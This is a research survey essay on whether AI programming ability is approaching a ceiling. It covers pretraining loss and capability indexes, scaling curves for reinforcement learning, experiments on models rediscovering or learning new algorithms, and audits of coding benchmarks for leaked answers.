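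However, a lower loss did not make GPT-4.5 the most capable model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The following comparison from the post, as restated in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Anthropic's research"), uses AECI, an index of overall capability.

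| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted code better than the other three and scored 10 points above GPT-4o, so its extra pretraining helped. But o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that difference to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal losses.

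AI coding ability improved faster after the reports of a slowdown. The research group METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in which these horizons doubled about every three and a half months in recent models, compared with seven months in the earlier estimate. Pretraining was yielding little at OpenAI, as reported, but those who inferred that AI programming was about to stall were wrong.

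### The shift to reinforcement learning and inference compute

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known *reasoning model*. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. This method links the scaling of training and inference, because longer reasoning uses more inference compute on every problem. It also offers a way around the shortage of human text, because models can train on problems with automatic checks, which are easier to produce for code than for most other work.

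Because these changes came together, nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time developers increased inference compute, made heavier use of reinforcement learning and released models that reason in text. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows a model five submissions and no external tools, where progress followed a single linear trend. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted settings. If so, part of the speed-up was specific to the kinds of work the models were trained on, which is a reason for caution about rare problems.

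### What a fitted upper limit means

Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured them in experiments that took over 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one processor. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 of the problems, and after every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each of these 16 times. The share of attempts that passed followed an S-shaped curve:

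R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the upper limit the curve approaches, C_mid is the amount of training needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For their preferred training recipe, ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues found A = 0.610, C_mid = 2,542 and B = 1.92. According to the formula, this recipe achieves half its possible gain after 2,542 GPU-hours and about 97% after 16,000. Further training, however long, would then improve the pass rate by less than two percentage points, which is a ceiling in the strict sense. The curves predicted results well. In the largest run, which used bigger batches of problems, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000.

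The ceiling moved when the researchers changed the recipe or the model, however.

| Set-up | Fitted upper limit A |
|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 |
| Longer reasoning (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.645 |
| Larger batches of problems | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 |
| Code problems, in a joint run with mathematics | 0.615 |

Repeated runs differed by up to 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. The score for code comes from different problems and can't be compared directly with the others. Llama-4 Scout also needed only a sixth as much reinforcement learning to match the smaller model's performance. One of the biggest improvements came from more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised the limit from 0.52 to 0.61 in an earlier version of the recipe. Anyone who had measured only the version without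 this change would have mistaken the effect of imprecise arithmetic for a limit of reinforcement learning.

Code approached its limit more slowly than mathematics. In the joint run, the fitted constants imply that mathematics reaches 99% of its gain after about 27,000 GPU-hours and code after about 113,000. A coding curve can therefore look flat for a long time while some gain still remains.

The estimated ceiling, A, also depends on the formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of the 100,000-hour run and got a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, though the actual curve leveled off near 0.65. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the power law's estimate to 0.74, while the S-curve gave 0.645 both times. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so A describes performance on a familiar type of problem. Scores on AIME, a mathematics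 contest for school students, rose along with that performance, but Khatri and colleagues did not study in detail how well the training carries over to other kinds of problem. A also does not show whether the model has learned new skills or only uses old ones more reliably.

### Was the speed-up a one-off?

Some observers argue that progress since 2024 has been fast because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning from a very small amount of compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used only 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero as on pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. From that level, a developer can increase reinforcement learning about 27-fold before it uses as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3 alone. Once reinforcement learning and pretraining use equal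 compute, further large increases require much more total compute, and chips, power and money limit how fast that can grow.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* thought Grok 4, and possibly GPT-5, had almost reached this point, and that an early end to the speed-up would leave the long-term trend less than a year ahead of where it would have been otherwise. Matheus Popst, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, similarly suggests that the labs are rapidly expanding methods that cost far more to scale but started from very low baselines. Popst adds that the acceleration began at least 18 months before coding tools could have helped researchers much, so AI speeding up its own development can't explain it.

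The record of individual companies partly supports this view. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Neither company sped up twice. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes, Anthropic simply got the same one-time increase in speed later. But each company kept improving at its new rate, so the evidence doesn't show when the faster progress will end.

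Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that growth in inference compute, which critics also consider unsustainable, probably doesn't explain most of the recent gains. A comment on it suggests checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than time horizons. If a task that takes a person twice as long costs twice as much to automate, the model remains as cheap relative to human labor, but if it costs four times as much, longer tasks will eventually become too expensive to automate.

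Another reply is that pretraining began to improve quickly again. Cotra and Denain found that from February 2026 OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models, and says groundbreaking mathematics begins at about 0.76. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) takes the data as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued.

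This acceleration may be another one-off. gw argues that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then scaled up on computing power it already had. The drop in loss also did not produce a matching jump in two broad indexes of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If gw is right, each one-off gain must end, but overall progress can continue if another gain arrives before the last one is exhausted, as happened in 2026.

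### More capability from the same computing power

Better methods also let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. Measuring this gain over several years is difficult because benchmarks saturate so quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave every model m a capability C_m and every benchmark b a difficulty D_b, and assumed that

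score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1 and α_b sets how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through others that overlap with both. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

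To separate better methods from more compute, Ho and colleagues assumed that C_m = k·log F + b, where F is training compute and b now stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three Llama families, because models in one family share the same data and methods. The average was k = 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of

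exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. With no growth in training compute at all, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, more than half the actual rate. The estimate is very uncertain, however, because it relies on so few families. The first two Llama generations imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. The full range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50.

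Anthropic's figures suggest that the gains from better methods have been substantial. On the day of Kaplan's post, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves and reveals three generations of powerful internal models"). Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates of about 5 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than twice as much training compute as these far less capable models from three years earlier. If better methods are worth a sixfold increase in compute each year, three years of them would be worth about 216 times as much compute.

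The comparison is limited because the figure covers single training runs and leaves out the experiments that led to them. Compute used for research can also reduce how much the final run needs, so a small final run doesn't show that progress took little compute overall.

The same figure helps to check the forecast that text will run out. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and the compute-optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a run of C operations needs √(20C/6) tokens. For 10^26 operations, that is about 18 trillion tokens, a small part of the effective general stock of 400 trillion. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that leading models may train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the same compute would use ten times as many tokens, or about 180 trillion,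 which is a little under half the stock.

Patel and Han also studied where efficiency gains in pretraining come from. They trained small models with every combination of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these gains cut it by a factor of about 1.9 a year, well below the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The lower figure leaves out reinforcement learning, and it comes from runs of at most 10^19 operations, ten million times smaller than a run of 10^26. Large models may benefit less from careful data selection, and new designs may be valuable mainly because they make very large runs possible.

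If data has driven most of the progress, the limited stock of text matters for efficiency as well as size, because developers can filter a fixed collection only so far. Patel and Han say that pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data added little, though they did not test this and have no particular reason to expect it.

### Why returns to one method don't settle the forecast

Khatri and colleagues could predict the second half of a training run from the first because the model, the problems and the recipe stayed the same. No company holds all three fixed for several years. Anyone forecasting that AI programming will stall therefore needs a reason to think that developers won't find another method, or that the next one will cost too much. Forecasting continued progress means assuming that new methods will keep arriving, which past progress doesn't guarantee. Ho and colleagues' range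 of 1 to 50 for yearly efficiency gains includes both possibilities.

Short stretches of the record are especially weak evidence. When Ho and colleagues ran their test for sudden accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it gave a false positive 38% of the time on average. A few disappointing or impressive releases can mislead in the same way.

These records are averages, so they are also a poor guide to rare skills. OpenAI's loss was measured on one company's modern codebase, and the capability indexes combine benchmarks that developers watch closely. The records are good evidence that current methods as a group had not hit a general ceiling by the end of 2026. Finding out whether models have also improved on rare and new problems requires tests on those problems.

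## Training experiments on whether models learn new algorithms

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a leading model was trained on, so they can't tell whether a program it writes is new. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models on data they made themselves, or by further training an open model on problems they invented. In such experiments, models do worse on programs structured differently from those in their training data. With suitable rewards, however, some have learned to solve a kind of problem they had failed thousands of times.

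### A map of seven million programs

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) devised a programming language so small that they could list every short program in it. Each program takes one number, x, and applies arithmetic, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root, as in sin(x) + x × x. They generated all programs with up to six operations, removed duplicates and programs with too few valid outputs, and kept about 7 million. A model is given 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden program and must write a program that behaves the same way. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on a million programs at a time, so they knew which programs were in each network's training data.

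They measured the distance between programs in two ways. To compare behavior, they ran each program on a fixed series of inputs and rescaled the outputs so that only the shape of the resulting curve mattered. To compare structure, they split each program's syntax tree, which records what each operation applies to, into small pieces and counted them. They compressed each result into 32 numbers, treated these as coordinates and measured the straight-line distance between programs.

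They then trained networks on the 80% of programs nearest the center of this space and tested them on programs from the outer 20%. When the outer programs were unusual in behavior, the networks solved 13.1% of problems on the first attempt, the same as inside the training region. When the programs were unusual in structure, the score fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of about 30%. The networks could produce unfamiliar behavior from familiar constructions, but they solved fewer problems that required unfamiliar constructions.

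Results also depended on how the training programs were chosen. A network trained on programs chosen for varied behavior solved 30.5% of test problems chosen the same way, but only about 10% of those chosen for varied structure. A network trained on programs that varied in both respects solved about 19% of each. Among problems unlike the training data, those the networks solved tended to be closer to a training example than those they failed. This fits Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval, but exact retrieval can't explain any of the successes, because no test program was in the training set.

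Larger networks did better on every test, but each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures widened. Voigt and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough and recommend combining networks with search. Scores were still rising, however, so the results don't show a strict ceiling. The largest networks had only eight layers, trained within a day on one processor, and wrote their answers without intermediate reasoning.

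### Removing the answer from a model's memory

Another way to control what a language model knows is to train it only on old text. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and a twin trained on modern text with the same computing power. *Introducing talkie* tested pairs of old-text and web-trained models on the HumanEval problems, with some Python functions as examples and 100 attempts per problem. One old-text model correctly wrote a function to decode a cipher that shifts letters by five places, by changing a plus sign to a minus sign in the encoding function from the prompt. The model had learned enough Python from the prompt to do this, but it was a small step beyond the example.

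Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried to make three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters forget well-known algorithms, 20 in all. They trained each model to stop revealing what it knew about a given algorithm, then set it programming tasks whose time limits called for an efficient method. The models could run code and received feedback on failed solutions.

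Without hints, the three models rediscovered Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes through a network, in 8.6%, 55.5% and 88.3% of trials. For nine of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded in any trial. These included Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices and the much simpler Moore voting algorithm, which finds the majority item in a list with a single counter. When given step-by-step descriptions, the two models that reason before answering solved tasks for all 20 algorithms at least some of the time, so they could write the code once they had the idea.

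The test could overstate or understate the models' ability to invent an algorithm. Traces of the forgotten algorithm may have helped the models, so Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rates as approximate upper limits. The forgetting procedure may also have damaged related knowledge that a real inventor would have had. In a milder test, the researchers left the models unchanged and only stopped them from writing the algorithm's name. Recovery rates still fell by 19% to 39%, which suggests that the models relied heavily on recalling the algorithm by name.

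### Why the base model can win with more attempts

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks should be better at producing new solutions, because it doesn't need examples to copy. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing trained models with their *base models*, the same models before reinforcement learning.

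The argument relies on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A single attempt can't show whether training taught a model anything new, because the base model may already be able to solve the problem but rarely do so. Over hundreds of attempts, a rare success will probably turn up. The base model should therefore catch up at large k if training only made existing solutions more frequent, and stay behind if training added new abilities.

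Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems. The base model solves an easy problem on 10% of attempts and a hard one on 1%. Training raises the success rate on easy problems to 90% but lowers it on hard ones to 0.1%, because the model now favors methods that suit easy problems. The expected scores are as follows:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
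| 1 | 5.5% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 37.3% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 81.6% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A model trained with reinforcement learning solves more problems than its base model when both get a few attempts at each problem, but the base model overtakes it between 10 and 100 attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern with several model families and training algorithms. On held-out problems from a mathematics collection, Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2% with one attempt and 69.1% with 256. After 450 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved 28.3% with one attempt and 63.9% with 256.

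Programming followed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues list results for about 50 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The base and trained models both solved 19 of them, the base model alone solved four, and the trained model alone solved one. The base model probably didn't succeed by luck, since a program has to pass every test. A model can guess the answer to a math problem, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare correct answers in mathematics and found at least one sound solution for most of the problems.

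The researchers also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, so it might have produced them itself. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practiced, made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. *Distillation*, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the score at every number of attempts (k).

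The last row of the table shows a weakness in the argument. The trained model in the example can still solve every hard problem, only less often, so a lower score at k = 256 doesn't prove that it has lost an ability. Success at a very large k doesn't prove much ability either, because random typing would eventually produce any program. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts, 128 or 1,024. The trained model is still far better for someone who can make only one attempt.

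### New successes hidden by losses

A total score can also hide new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why, using the formula for a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of solving the problem on each attempt, p, is probably near 1/8. Its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is then 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts more alike, so that it stops finding solutions it used to find occasionally. In one run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256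 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning made some of them solvable but made a larger number of other problems unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's score on the harder tests. Standard training therefore reduces the number of solvable problems partly because it concentrates on problems the model can already solve.

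The improved training method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, or three more problems out of 30. On a larger set of olympiad problems, it only matched the base model's 78.5%, while one standard method fell to 68.7%. All these experiments tested 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics, so they are better evidence against Yue and colleagues' inference than for any large gain in ability.

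### What longer training gained and lost

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. In a 2025 project called ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer. To keep the model exploring, they periodically reset the reference model, which limits how far training can change the trained model's behavior. They reported that the trained model could solve types of puzzle on which the base model did poorly.

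In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested ProRL's models with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per problem. Four of ProRL's creators co-wrote the paper. For ProRL's second version, the researchers sorted 3,404 questions by which models solved them at least once.

| Solved by | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Base model only | 175 |
| ProRL only | 48 |
| Neither | 793 |

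ProRL gained some problems but lost more than three times as many. On one version of LiveCodeBench, the first ProRL model gained 10 problems and lost 21. Some of ProRL's most impressive improvements were gains in reliability. On a hard set of graph-coloring puzzles, it solved 96% with one attempt while the base model solved 12%, but both solved 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other types of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead of the base model at the largest number of attempts tested.

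Part of ProRL's original advantage came from formatting. The automatic checker often rejected the form of the base model's answers, while ProRL had learned the accepted form by training on the same kinds of puzzle. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more forms of answer. They still found some new successes, so longer training can let a model solve new problems, but ProRL is weak evidence that it does so broadly. The losses were much smaller in models with 14 billion parameters. Out of 2,950 questions, one of these models gained the ability to solve 8 and lost the ability to solve 23.

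### Learning a puzzle family from zero

The clearest success comes from DELTA, a set of programming problems that Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Some of the problems are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. Sun, Cao and colleagues turned the game into a text-based programming language that no model had seen and wrote new puzzles for it. In one family of puzzles, HAS, the program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern of colors.

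Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 HAS test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures imply an average success rate below about 0.02%. They are stronger evidence of inability than repeated failure on one problem, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed. Progress soon stalled, but the model could now solve a few puzzles, though fewer than 1%. They then rewarded only programs that passed every test. Almost nothing changed for about 450 more training steps, and then the success rate jumped to nearly 100%. They call this jump *grokking*, a term for sudden learning after a long plateau.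 If they had stopped training during this plateau, the model would have seemed to have hit a ceiling.

Whether Qwen3 learned a new algorithm depends on what counts as new. The language and puzzles were new, but the programs resemble finite-state automata, simple pattern-recognizing machines taught in computer science courses. Qwen3's training data almost certainly covered these. The model may have learned to express a familiar idea in a new language, which is still useful for programming in rare languages.

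With the same method, the model began to pass more of the individual tests on a harder Manufactoria family but never solved a whole puzzle. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues skipped the partial rewards and first trained the model on an easier family. Pattern-matching puzzles prepared it well for HAS, but number-comparison puzzles did not, even though the two kinds were about equally difficult.

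### Which skills transferred

DELTA also tests how well a learned skill transfers to different problems. Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write simulations of balls bouncing inside polygons, using six types of basic problem, such as those with a rotating container or several balls. They then tested it on three kinds of changes to these problems.

| Change in the test problems | Success after training |
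|---|---|
| Harder versions of the same problems | 50–75% on easy, 15–50% on medium, under 10% on hard |
| New combinations of trained features | 60–70% |
| Different dynamics, such as perfectly repeating paths | Near zero |

Before training, the model had solved almost none of the new combinations. Sun and colleagues suggest that these combinations are easier in code than in mathematics, because a programmer can often join two working modules without inventing a new step. The repeating paths required the model to notice a special property of the starting conditions, and its training had never rewarded anything similar.

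Other experiments differ on how much a model must know before it can combine skills. In work described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yuan and colleagues taught models functions f and g separately and withheld f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn to combine the two and apply that ability elsewhere. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* that reinforcement learning built new combined strategies, but only in models that had already mastered each skill.

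*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. In its algebra problems, reinforcement learning helped a model solve chains of three to five parts if the model had seen two-part examples beforehand. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model had every separate skill. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on single data-structure operations also didn't reliably help with sequences of operations, so developers may need to train models on the combinations themselves.

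The structure of a combination also affects how easily models learn it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied this with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve problems with more numbers than those in training and to build expressions with new shapes. They learned balanced expressions before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on some nested shapes.

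Making a model's existing skills more reliable can also let it solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes this to how errors compound over a chain of steps. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes the chain about once in a thousand attempts, but at 90% per step it succeeds about 35% of the time. Training that only sharpens single steps would let the model often solve a problem it almost never solved before. On this account, the disagreement over whether training produces "sharpening" or "new ability" is partly about terminology.

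### When every attempt fails

Problems that a model never solves remain the main obstacle. Many developers use a training algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If every attempt fails, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports that GRPO produced little or no improvement on problems a model had failed 64 times. Chen, Zheng and colleagues got a model to learn from such problems by giving every failure a fixed penalty, which pushed the model toward approaches it hadn't tried.

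Two studies of code found problems on which training helped little or not at all. In *DRIVE* (2025), a model trained on contest programming barely improved on hard problems, even when it practiced a single one for 60 steps. However, more attempts per problem sped up learning, and learning one hard problem could help with others. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) tested models on code that describes computer chips. Reinforcement learning helped most on problems with initial success rates below 20%, but 10 of the 156 problems had a success rate of zero in every test. The paper calls this "a hard ceiling", though it is a limit of the training methods tested there. The HAS puzzles looked just as impossible before researchers added partial rewards.

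Test settings can also make a model score zero on problems it can solve. *POPE* (2026) warns that pass@k can be too low when a test cuts off long answers, so its developers let a model write up to 32,000 tokens. Chen, Zheng and colleagues capped answers at 4,096 tokens, so some of the failures they counted may have been unfinished solutions.

### From small models to leading systems

Most of the reinforcement learning experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest in Yue and colleagues' study had 32 billion. The experiments usually gave the model one chance to answer before its answer was checked, whereas an agent can revise its work. Yue and colleagues suggest that this kind of repeated interaction might overcome the limits they found. The leading companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to judge how closely it resembles these experiments.

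Those companies can also combine methods by rewarding partial progress, as in DELTA, and then distilling the resulting solutions into another model. A limit on what reinforcement learning adds in one run therefore doesn't necessarily limit a series of models. Partial rewards are easy to provide for a program with many tests, but much harder for a change to an old banking system that has no tests.

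To find out whether reinforcement learning gave a leading model new abilities or only made its existing ones reliable enough to combine, researchers would have to test the version from before reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same tools and a very large number of attempts.

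## Audits of benchmarks for leaked answers and broken tests

Claims about what leading models can do rest mostly on benchmark scores. These scores can be too high if answers leaked into the training data, letting a model pass problems it couldn't otherwise solve, or too low if faulty tests reject correct solutions. Auditors have found both faults in the most widely used coding benchmarks.

### How a leak inflates a score

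Suppose a model can solve a share q of a benchmark's problems on its own and remembers the answers to a share c, with no connection between the two. It will then score

q + c(1 − q)

Leaked answers inflate scores most on problems that are hard for the model. A model that can solve 40% of the problems and has memorized half the answers scores 70%, a gain of 30 points. A model that can solve 90% scores 95% with the same leak, a gain of only 5 points, because it could already solve most of the leaked problems.

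Developers usually look for leaks by string matching. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each test item, picked three random stretches of 50 characters, and discarded the item if any of them appeared in the training data. The blog article *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* calls this method brittle because it would miss a copy of a problem with different names and numbers. Some benchmark makers also put a unique line of text, called a *canary string*, in their files so that developers can find those files and exclude them. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) points out that BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, ended up in GPT-4's training data despite its canary strings.

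Outsiders can instead ask a model for details it could know only if it had seen the test. According to the blog article, when GPT-4 was given the title of a Codeforces problem, it produced a link to the problem's contest, though the round number was off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have remembered the link. But recall is a poor measure of how much a leak raises a score. Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-4 was better at solving problems that appeared often on GitHub, but no better at recalling their titles.

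### Scores before and after the training cutoff

A *date split* compares a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff, the date after which its developers collected little or no training text. Auditors can often run this test without access to the training data because many developers announce the cutoff. The model is unlikely to have seen the later problems, so a sharp drop in its score at the cutoff suggests that it remembered some of the earlier ones.

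In March 2023, the engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4, whose training cutoff was September 2021, solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* found that the model regularly solved easy problems from before September 5, 2021, but none from after September 12. Contest authors are unlikely to have made their easy problems much harder within a week, which suggests that the earlier problems had leaked into the training data. The leak didn't affect OpenAI's published Codeforces result, because OpenAI had used recent problems, on which GPT-4 did very poorly.

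Roberts and colleagues repeated the comparison with 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub. For problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4's odds of passing a test case rose by 4.5% with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of this count. For later problems, the estimated increase was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4% to +1.4%. If the later problems were harder, that would explain lower scores, but not why the GitHub count stopped predicting them.

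Among problems published after its training cutoff, GPT-4 still did better on the easier ones, as human programmers do, so memory wasn't the whole explanation. Roberts and colleagues also tested it on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that usually take a program to solve. GPT-4 solved none of the 73 puzzles published after its cutoff. However, they asked only for the numerical answer, so this is weak evidence about its programming ability.

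*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) turned splitting problems by date into a standard test. It contains 511 problems published on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and May 2024, with their release dates, so testers can evaluate a new model using only problems published after its training cutoff. A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters passed about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month the model was released. GPT-4o's score also dropped on LeetCode problems published after its cutoff.

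The same models' scores stayed fairly stable on AtCoder problems, and several other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, showed no drastic drop on any site. Contamination evidently varied by developer and by website. The lack of a drastic drop in those other models also makes it less likely that LeetCode problems had suddenly become harder.

A benchmark of this kind only works while someone keeps adding problems. *USA* (September 2026), a paper on training language agents, uses a LiveCodeBench release whose newest problems date from April 2025, so a model with a later training cutoff could have seen every problem in it. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) also relies on continual updates, with problems from Codeforces and the main programming olympiads.

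### The same problems in four languages

In *Perish or Flourish*, Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) control better for changes in difficulty. They tested GPT-4o on 721 LeetCode problems in Java and three less common languages, Scala, OCaml and Haskell, and split the problems into six groups by date. In Java, GPT-4o passed 52.0% of the older problems but 32.8% of those published after its training cutoff. Its pass rate fell from 35.8% to 21.6% in Scala and stayed low and stable in OCaml and Haskell.

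If the later problems had just been harder, GPT-4o should have done worse on them in all four languages. Lang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's training data contained many Java solutions to the older problems but few in OCaml or Haskell. With six equal groups of about 120 problems, chance would typically shift the difference between two groups by about six percentage points, so the 19-point drop in Java is unlikely to be due to chance.

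Leaked solutions may also explain part of the gap between common and rare languages. Over all dates, GPT-4o passed 43.7% of the problems in Java and 36.2% in OCaml, but its Java score after the cutoff was no higher than its overall OCaml score. Haskell remained harder, with an overall pass rate of 27.2%. These figures come from one 2024 model with a single attempt at each problem. EsoLang-Bench goes further in avoiding familiar solutions by using deliberately obscure programming languages.

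### Duplicates that string matching misses

A date split can't exclude new problems that restate old ones, such as a tram-scheduling puzzle adapted from one about buses. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such semantic duplicates in the publicly released training data of the model Olmo 3. They call training on semantic duplicates of test items *soft contamination*.

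They searched about 260 gigabytes of text, made up of a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later training stages. They converted each text and each test problem into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each problem, they took up to 100 candidates per dataset from the most similar 0.1% of the texts. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each candidate was a semantic duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck those that Flash accepted. A candidate counted as a duplicate if it posed the same task or a more general one, or if it supplied the insight needed to solve the test problem.

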